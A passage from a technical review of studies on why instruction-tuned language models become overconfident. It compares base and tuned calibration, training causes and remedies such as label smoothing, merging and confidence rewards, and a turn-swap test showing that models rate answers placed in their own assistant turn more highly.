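The template had a less consistent effect, raising the ECE in 12 combinations and lowering it in six. The clearest exception to the increase is Llama 3.1 8B, whose ECE fell with the template from 0.280 to 0.233 for P(True) and from 0.649 to 0.513 for stated percentages. The ECE also fell for P(True) in both Qwen3 models, for the verbal scale in Gemma 3 27B, and, by only 0.0002, for stated percentages in Gemma 3 4B.

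Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern. Tuning raised the ECE of its stated percentages from 0.173 to 0.214, and the template then raised it to 0.414, an increase about five times as large. Anyone measuring the template's effect on a particular model should therefore test that model with the elicitation method they plan to use.

In this experiment, the template also placed the supplied answer in the assistant turn, so the template's measured effect includes any bias the model has toward answers presented as its own. Isolating that bias requires keeping the template and moving only the answer out of the assistant turn.

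The base models are a poor standard for stated confidence. The percentages they stated had an average ECE of 0.393, far worse than their token probabilities. This is unsurprising, because next-token training does not specifically teach a model to report a percentage that matches its accuracy.

### Merging the base and tuned weights

Other researchers have compared base and tuned models without testing the template separately. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven base and tuned pairs of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The base models had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07, and the tuned models between 0.33 and 0.66. Accuracy changed by 3 percentage points or less in every pair, so the extra calibration error came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science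 questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

Their remedy is to merge the two models. In the simplest version, each weight of the merged model is a weighted average:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned model. Hu and colleagues mainly used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Neither method needs further training.

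The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval measures how often a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum length, and ToxiGen measures how well it avoids toxic text. Higher scores are better on both.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
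| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Merging the models halfway cut the tuned model's ECE by half and gave higher accuracy than either original. The ECE also rose with each 0.1 increase in λ, as one would expect if the tuned weights caused most of the miscalibration.

But the halfway model lost about 30 percentage points on IFEval and almost all of the safety improvement on ToxiGen. Even at λ = 0.9, about two-thirds of that improvement was gone. Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model is no less safe than the base model, which is already public. Someone running a public chatbot, though, would be replacing the tuned model, so merging would make the chatbot less safe. The method also needs both sets of weights, so users of commercial models can't apply it.

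Temperature adjustment is the obvious alternative. Hu and colleagues object that it needs a set of questions with known answers for each task and can't improve accuracy. But it leaves the model's replies and safety training unchanged, which is an advantage for someone who only needs a better confidence figure.

### Stated confidence in other studies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 16 base models and 14 tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The average ECE was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned models, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

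However, the two groups received different prompts. The base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6, or 4 and 5 in a second version of the prompt. The tuned models received instructions in a system prompt, with a format example that had a score of 2. The team's tests showed that example scores affect the scores a model reports, and that very high examples raise them. The mid-scale examples may therefore have kept the base models' confidence down. Copying is less likely to explain the tuned models' high scores, because their example was so low. The gap of 0.096 still combines the effects of tuning, examples and format.

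*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) is a smaller study that avoids the difference in prompts, but its result is less simple. It compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. It first took each model's most likely answer, then showed the model the question again with this "selected answer" and asked for the probability that it was correct. The paper's description of the method does not mention a chat template.

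The ECE of the token probabilities rose after tuning in all nine combinations of model and test. Average stated confidence also rose in all nine, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six.

This is because many of the base models were underconfident when they stated a probability. On ARC-Easy, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 49.2% but was right 82.2% of the time. The tuned version had the same accuracy but stated an average confidence of 90.4%. Tuning turned a large underestimate into a smaller overestimate, and the ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085.

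Errors in confidence can cancel out in the average. On MMLU, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had an average confidence of 68.7% and was right 71.7% of the time, a gap of only 3 percentage points, but its ECE was 0.298.

The evidence that tuning raises confidence is more consistent than the evidence that it harms the calibration of stated confidence. Whether higher confidence harms calibration depends on how overconfident or underconfident the base model was.

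### Why the results differ in size

The table compares average ECE across the studies. The tuned figures for Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the chat template, and the averages for Proskurina and colleagues and Hu and colleagues are calculated from their per-model results.

| Study | Confidence and test | Answers scored | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Token probability, MMLU | Probably the chosen one | 0.062 | 0.220 |
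| Proskurina and colleagues | Token probability, MMLU | The chosen one | 0.020 | 0.165 |
| Hu and colleagues | Token probability, MMLU-Pro | The chosen one | 0.044 | 0.509 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Stated percentage, MMLU | All four | 0.393 | 0.608 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Stated probability, MMLU | The chosen one | 0.313 | 0.296 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stated score, eight tasks | The chosen one | 0.191 | 0.287 |

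Much of the difference in token probabilities comes from the difficulty of the questions. If a model assigns 100% probability to every answer it chooses, its ECE equals its error rate. Such a model has an ECE of 0.20 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.70 if it is right 30% of the time.

Gemma 3 4B appears in two of the studies and is close to this limit in both. On MMLU it was wrong on 42% of questions and had an ECE of 0.42. On MMLU-Pro it was wrong on 70% and had an ECE of 0.64. The ECE was higher on MMLU-Pro because the model was wrong more often while its confidence stayed about the same.

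The choice of answers matters more for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, only a quarter of which were correct. The base models were already overconfident across these options, so any general increase in confidence made calibration worse. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, which was right between 57% and 85% of the time. Several base models stated confidence well below that, so an increase could bring it closer to their accuracy. The same change in a model can therefore worsen measured calibration in one study and improve it in the other.

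The prompt can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ranking. The tuned models agreed more than the base models at every size, with or without the chat template. For the tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, however, the template made the average margin much larger.

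Instruction-tuned models also differ in how they were trained. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one Mistral-7B lineage and found that the one trained with direct preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

When most of these conditions are alike, the results can agree closely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues both measured the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Tuning raised the ECE by 0.051 in the first study, with the plain prompt, and by 0.054 in the second. The base model's ECE differed more, at 0.066 in one study and 0.005 in the other, so the change from tuning may carry over between studies better than the ECE of either version.

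## Finding which part of training causes the overconfidence

Tuning accounts for most of the measured loss of calibration, but it has several stages with different data and goals. Researchers have proposed causes in each stage, and another in the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

| Proposed cause | Where it acts | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| One target answer per example | Supervised fine-tuning | Label smoothing |
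| Reward models that favour high stated confidence | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Reward confidence only when the reply is good |
| Preference collapse | Any training on preferences | More fine-tuning on questions with known answers |
| A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A separate reward for confidence |
| No credit for "I don't know" | Benchmarks | A penalty for wrong answers |

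All of these causes could operate at once. A successful remedy is only weak evidence for the cause it targets, because almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration.

### One target answer per example

In supervised fine-tuning, only the next token of the example reply counts as correct, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1. Varied replies to similar requests keep the probabilities below 1. But a fine-tuning dataset is far smaller than the pretraining text, so a large model can memorize many of the examples, and then the variation does little to keep the probabilities below 1.

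Label smoothing changes the target probabilities. With a vocabulary of K tokens and a smoothing rate β, the target is 1 − β + β/K for the token in the example and β/K for every other token. At β = 0.1, the example's token has a target just above 0.9, and the loss rises if the model assigns it a much higher probability.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned base models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

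| Model | Smoothing rate | Alpaca data | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine combinations and changed accuracy by about 1 percentage point or less. The training data also affected ECE. Without smoothing, Mistral-7B's ECE was almost twice as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes.

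Huang and colleagues explain the damage differently. They argue that calibration on unfamiliar questions depends on how varied a model's internal features are, and cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made features less varied. The results in the table don't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one about single targets.

Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that a large vocabulary and a small internal dimension make it hard for a model to concentrate its probability on one token. Such a model has less overconfidence to remove, and smoothing can't correct underconfidence. Gemma 2 2B is an exception, which they attribute to a cap on the scores that the model converts to probabilities. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their argument, since a cap should make extreme probabilities harder to reach.

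Smoothing can take a lot of memory because it needs the scores of every token in the vocabulary, while some memory-saving versions of the loss rely on needing only one. The team wrote a routine that used 1,164 megabytes for a batch of 8,192 tokens, compared with 16,000 for a standard compiled version, but took 17% longer.

### Reward models that favour confident replies

If a reward model gives higher scores to replies that state high confidence, the language model will learn to state high confidence.

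In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) score to each reply. Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse of its pair. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply had a high one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often.

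This shows that the bias exists, but it may rarely affect training because ordinary training prompts seldom ask for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues therefore trained several versions of Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for confidence while the reward model stayed the same. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence when the model answered without reasoning first.

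| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation (PPO-C) | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

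Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on these three tests. It raised the ECE of Llama 3 8B in only 3 of 12 comparisons, which covered six tests with and without reasoning. For Mistral-7B without reasoning, it raised the ECE on five of the six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time. These results don't support a general claim that PPO makes stated confidence less calibrated than supervised fine-tuning does.

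Adding requests for confidence to the training prompts lets the bias affect training directly, and it made the ECE worse than it was with ordinary PPO in 9 of the 12 Llama comparisons. This result is better evidence for the proposed cause, although the new prompts also changed the training data in other ways.

PPO-M corrects the reward model itself. The team copied each good and bad reply with both a high and a low confidence score, then trained the reward model to prefer the high score on good replies and the low score on bad ones.

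PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply with its confidence score removed, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a poor reply earns 0.6. A stated confidence of 0.9 gives an adjusted reward of 0.28, while a stated confidence of 0.1 gives 0.92.

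Neither method needs answer keys, and both kept scores on general conversation tests close to those of ordinary PPO. But neither rewards an accurate probability. Under the PPO-C formula, the best confidence is 1 for any reply whose expected score is above average and 0 for any reply whose expected score is below. PPO-C also did little to improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was 0.584, against 0.589 for supervised fine-tuning alone, so the lower ECE barely helps a user find wrong answers.

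### Preference collapse

Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. A model that reflected their preferences would produce A 70% of the time when choosing between the two. A model with preference collapse produces A almost every time.

The loss in direct preference optimization shows how this can happen. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, the loss is

−log σ(β × log(r_A / r_B))

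where r is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. (This β is unrelated to the smoothing rate.)

If the training data contain all the ratings, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.7, which requires log(r_A / r_B) to be 0.847/β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, training makes A about 4,800 times as probable as B if the two start out equal. At β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments in *Know When You're Wrong*, it makes A about 23 million times as probable. The model therefore almost never produces B, even though σ matches the raters' 70% exactly. If the data contain only one rating for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows.

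Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Their experiments mainly test a remedy they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models that they describe as preference-aligned, using log loss on the answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They then tested the models on other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training. Each cell gives the ECE on questions from the training sources first and on ARC-Challenge second.

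| Method | Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | Vicuna 7B | Olmo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.201, 0.132 |
| Temperature adjustment | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.080, 0.099 |
| Label smoothing | 0.190, 0.101 | 0.122, 0.082 | 0.101, 0.050 | 0.187, 0.112 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.024, 0.069 | 0.038, 0.033 | 0.054, 0.023 | 0.065, 0.042 |

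The fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE on familiar sources for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a simple temperature adjustment did as well or better for two of the four. The team chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so the results don't show how common or severe the problem is. The team also noted that Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated.

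Label smoothing had a much smaller effect in Xiao and colleagues' experiments than in Huang and colleagues'. Huang's group applied it while turning a base model into a chat model, whereas Xiao's group applied it after preference training had made the models overconfident.

Xiao and colleagues also found limits to training for calibration. Training only to reduce ECE lowered accuracy to 25%, because a model that assigns every option a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated. When they trained on the question text as well as the answer, accuracy reached 90% on the familiar sources but calibration was poor. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to this second method gave Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B an accuracy of 83% and an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, though, its accuracy was no higher than with the simpler fine-tuning.

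### A reward for right answers only

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't need human raters or reward models, but its reward can still favor overconfidence. In the earlier example, option A is correct 60% of the time, and the average reward is highest when the model always picks A. Let q be the probability of A and z the difference between the model's internal scores for A and B, so that q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z changes the average reward at a rate of 0.2q(1 − q) and reduces the average log loss at a rate of 0.6 − q. The first rate is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so training on the reward keeps pushing q toward 1, whereas training on log loss pushes q toward 0.6.

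| Probability on option A | Pressure on z from the reward | Pressure on z from log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.050 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | +0.048 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.018 | −0.30 |
| 0.99 | +0.002 | −0.39 |

Log loss moves the probability toward 0.6 from either side, while the reward always raises it, though more weakly as the probability approaches 1.

A strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model can stop this early. If the penalty has weight β and the starting probability is 0.6, the optimal odds of A against B are 1.5 × e^(0.2/β). That gives a probability of 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. *Know When You're Wrong* uses β = 0.001 in its reinforcement learning runs, which makes the probability practically 1.

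*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general proof that the best policy puts all its probability on a single response. This claim is slightly too strong, because a policy that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. But every best policy assigns no probability to wrong answers on the training questions. Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty then extends to similar questions that the model gets wrong.

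They tested the effect on Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. If five of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29.

Average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests and includes two remedies, RLCR and DCPO.

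| Training | Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| None beyond the released model | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO reduced the ECE even though confidence rose, because accuracy rose too. To isolate overconfidence, Ma and colleagues use a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probability, this overconfidence measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their published formula, it cannot exceed the ordinary ECE, which was 0.248, so they probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. That average can rise simply because fewer answers fall into those bins.

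It is clearer that confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC of token probability fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and that of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance. The released Qwen3-8B had already been tuned, so these figures show the effect of further reinforcement learning, not of all the tuning since the base model.

RLCR, an earlier method, has the model state a confidence c and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

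p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for a stated confidence of 1. The reward also still favours the answer most likely to be right, but in practice RLCR had lower accuracy than GRPO.

Ma and colleagues attribute this loss to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. If confident responses are right more often, training for accuracy makes confident responses more common. In an overconfident model, training for calibration makes them rarer, so the two updates partly cancel out.

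Their method, DCPO, avoids this by separating the updates. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for confidence changes only those of the confidence tokens. When the team removed this separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

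The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes whether the individual answer was right with the share of the group's answers that were right. This is not a proper scoring rule. If the two are weighted equally and 60% of answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right then gets the highest expected reward by stating 80% confidence, even though only 60% of them are right. Using only the group's share would fix this in theory, but it gave a worse ECE (0.209) in the experiments.

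### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues point to a cause outside the training algorithm, which is how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark score will tend to choose ones that make models guess rather than abstain.

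This argument about incentives explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. The benchmark would give a model's best guess the same score whether the model sounded certain or added that it was only 5% confident, so it neither rewards nor penalizes false confidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, which would make it worthwhile for models to abstain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a compatible proposal that every leaderboard add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method.

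Making models more truthful may also cause some of the loss of calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a base model with good predictive performance will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Developers use later training to make these statements less common, but this also makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

### When calibration over meanings survives tuning

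The experiments so far mostly use multiple-choice letters or stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues studied open-ended answers by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning as well as base training, because both use log loss. It also requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first token. For example, the model must be able to predict how often it will answer "Paris", but not whether "Paris" is correct.

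To test this requirement, the team added a small component to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict this distribution from the question alone. Models whose component predicted the distribution well also tended to be well calibrated.

A model that reasons step by step often fails this requirement, because it may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. This can make it underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at an arithmetic problem agree, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to such problems may almost always be right. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. The direction of tuning's effect on a reasoning model can therefore vary between tests.

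### Why supervised fine-tuning can both harm and restore calibration

Huang and colleagues attribute poor calibration to supervised fine-tuning, while *Know When You're Wrong* recommends supervised fine-tuning to fix it. The second study compared three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each trained further on the same questions with a different method. The model's developers had already used reinforcement learning as the last stage of its original training. The table gives averages over seven tests.

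| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Further reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The change is clear on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The team sorted the released model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 100%, while accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence ranged from 61% to 99% and followed accuracy much more closely.

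This made confidence thresholds usable. In one application, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the released model, but from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning.

The two studies used very different kinds of supervised fine-tuning:

| | Huang and colleagues | *Know When You're Wrong* |
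|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base models | A chat model already trained with reinforcement learning |
| Training data | General instructions and replies | Training questions from the same benchmarks as the test |
| Practice at judging answers | Not a specific aim | Right and wrong answers of its own, with labels |

Log loss favours calibration only on text that resembles the training data, and general instruction data have little in common with MMLU. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training and test questions came from the same sources, and the model was trained on the exact judgement it was tested on. The model was well calibrated, as expected from log loss under those conditions.

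The word "restore" is too strong, because the study did not measure Qwen3-4B before its original reinforcement learning and so can't show how much calibration that stage removed. Further reinforcement learning and preference optimization also lowered the ECE slightly, which the study attributes to higher accuracy. Those two methods left most of the miscalibration in place, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused it.

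The source of the training answers also affects accuracy. When the team fine-tuned the model on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but it rose to 94.6% when the team used correct solutions the model had generated. A developer who adds a final round of supervised fine-tuning can therefore avoid some of the harm by keeping the model's own style of reasoning.

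It is less certain how far the benefit extends beyond the training questions. The best evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose fine-tuning lowered the ECE on ARC-Challenge for all four models. But ARC-Challenge is another multiple-choice test, so the result provides little evidence of a benefit on open-ended questions.

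## Testing whether a model favours its own answers

In the earlier comparison of tuned models with and without a chat template, the template always put the supplied answer in the assistant turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore ran another test that kept the weights and template the same and moved only the answer. This only requires editing the prompt, so it avoids the expense of retraining the model.

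### The turn-swap test

The test uses the same six instruction-tuned models and the four-option questions of MMLU. For each question, the experimenter:

1. picks one of the four options and writes it into the assistant turn as a finished reply
2. asks, in a new user turn, how confident the model is that the answer is correct
3. puts the same question and option into a single user turn and asks again
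4. subtracts the user-turn confidence from the assistant-turn confidence
5. repeats this for the other three options.

If a model gives Venus a 70% chance of being the planet with the shortest year when that answer is in the assistant turn, and 45% when it is in the user turn, the difference is 25 percentage points. The test puts every option in both turns, so a general preference for one letter can't by itself produce a difference.

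These are the two prompts for a stated percentage.

| Part of the prompt | Answer in the assistant turn | Answer in the user turn |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "Answer the following multiple-choice question." | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)." |
| Question and options | First user turn | The only user turn |
| Supplied answer | "Answer: A", in an assistant turn | "Answer: A", in the same user turn |
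| Request, on a scale from 0% to 100% | "how confident are you that your answer is correct?", in a second user turn | "how confident are you that the answer is correct?", in the same user turn |

The verbal scale uses the same two layouts and adds the list of seven labels. The team also ran the test with P(True).

### How much confidence rises

All six models were more confident on average when the answer was in the assistant turn, whichever method the team used. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

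| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Neighbouring labels on the verbal scale are 16.7 points apart, so the average rise there is a little more than one and a half labels.

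The rise in confidence varies so much between models and methods that a figure for one model and method is a poor estimate for another. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed its stated percentages, while Qwen3 30B raised them by 35 points. The order of the models also depends on the method, since Qwen3 30B had the smallest rise for P(True) and the largest for the other two. Model size had no consistent effect, as the larger Llama model had a smaller rise than the 8B version on every method, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models had much bigger rises in stated percentages than the smaller ones.

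The "up to 26% higher confidence" in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points and corresponds to the 26.8-point average for the verbal scale. A rise from 40% to 66%, for example, is 26 points but 65% in relative terms. The verbal scale's average is the largest of the three, and the largest rise for a single model was 46 points. According to the abstract, moving the answer also improves calibration by up to 26%, which corresponds to a fall of 0.261 in ECE. This is a relative improvement of about half, because the verbal scale's ECE was 0.501 with the answer in the assistant turn.

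### Effect on calibration

Calibration was worse in the assistant turn on average for every method.

| Average rise in the assistant turn | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.252 |

For stated percentages and the verbal scale, the rise in ECE almost equals the rise in confidence. This follows from the design, which uses the same options in both versions, so exactly a quarter of the supplied answers are correct in each. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus 0.25, so any increase in confidence raises ECE by the same amount.

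P(True) is different because some of the confidence figures in the user turn were too low. With Qwen3 4B, P(True) was 16.4 points higher in the assistant turn, but the ECE was only 0.002 higher. That can only happen if part of the rise corrected underconfidence while the rest added overconfidence. The Brier score still got worse by 0.011. Because higher confidence in the assistant turn doesn't always mean a higher ECE, a tester should report the changes in both confidence and ECE.

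Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also plotted each answer's confidence in the user turn against its confidence in the assistant turn. Confidence was higher in the assistant turn for most answers, both right and wrong. The gap was clearest in a group of wrong answers with confidence near zero in the user turn and up to 60% in the assistant turn. They did not calculate AUROC for the two versions, so it is unclear how much the answer's position affects a user's ability to pick out mistakes.

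### The significance tests

The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for confidence and Brier scores. It computes the difference between the two versions for each supplied answer, ranks these differences by size, and tests whether the ranks of the positive ones add up to more than expected by chance. All 18 differences in confidence and all 18 in Brier score were significant at p < 0.01.

ECE is not defined for a single answer, so the team used a paired bootstrap instead. They resampled the results 1,000 times, calculated the difference in ECE each time, and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Of the 18 differences tested, 15 were significant. The exceptions were P(True) in Qwen3 4B and both forms of stated confidence in Llama 3.1 70B. The results table marks significance at p < 0.01 for ECE too, although a 95% interval only supports p < 0.05.

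MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, and on a sample of that size even the 1.5-point rise in Llama 3.1 70B can be statistically significant, though it would make little difference to a user. A significant result also applies only to the model tested. The evidence for a general bias is that all six models moved in the same direction, but they come from only three developers.

### Confidence summed over four options

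Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, the total was between about 198% and 315% in the assistant turn, depending on the method, and between about 135% and 243% in the user turn.

This check needs no answer key, so a tester can use it on questions whose answers nobody has confirmed, as long as exactly one of the options is right.

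The total is four times the average confidence per option, so it adds no separate evidence of ownership bias beyond the result above. The lower figures, 198% and 135%, differ by 63 points, which is four times the 15.8-point rise for P(True). They imply an average confidence of about 50% per option in the assistant turn and 34% in the user turn. The correct average is 25%, so moving the answer to the user turn reduces the excess but doesn't remove it.

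### Other tasks and GPT-5.2

A list of options might affect confidence, so the team repeated the test on three sets of questions without options: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and an open-ended version of MMLU. They also tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the original multiple-choice questions. The table shows the rise in confidence in percentage points, averaged over the six open-weight models except in the last row.

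| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, four options, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the three open-ended tests, confidence was higher in the assistant turn for all 54 combinations of model, method and test, and 49 of the differences were significant. The average ECE rose by 0.063 to 0.181.

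On GSM8K, stated confidence rose by only 0.7 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.6 for Gemma 3 27B, although it rose by more than 30 points for both models on multiple-choice MMLU. Strong models solve most GSM8K problems, so their confidence was probably close to 100% in both turns and had little room to rise. Llama 3.1 70B's confidence, however, rose more on GSM8K (17.0 points) than on MMLU (1.5 points).

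Average confidence also doesn't measure the whole effect. On TruthfulQA, the stated percentages of Llama 3.1 70B rose by an average of only 1.2 points, but their ECE rose by 0.074. The average rise is too small to explain the loss of calibration, so the position of the answer must also have changed which answers received high or low confidence.

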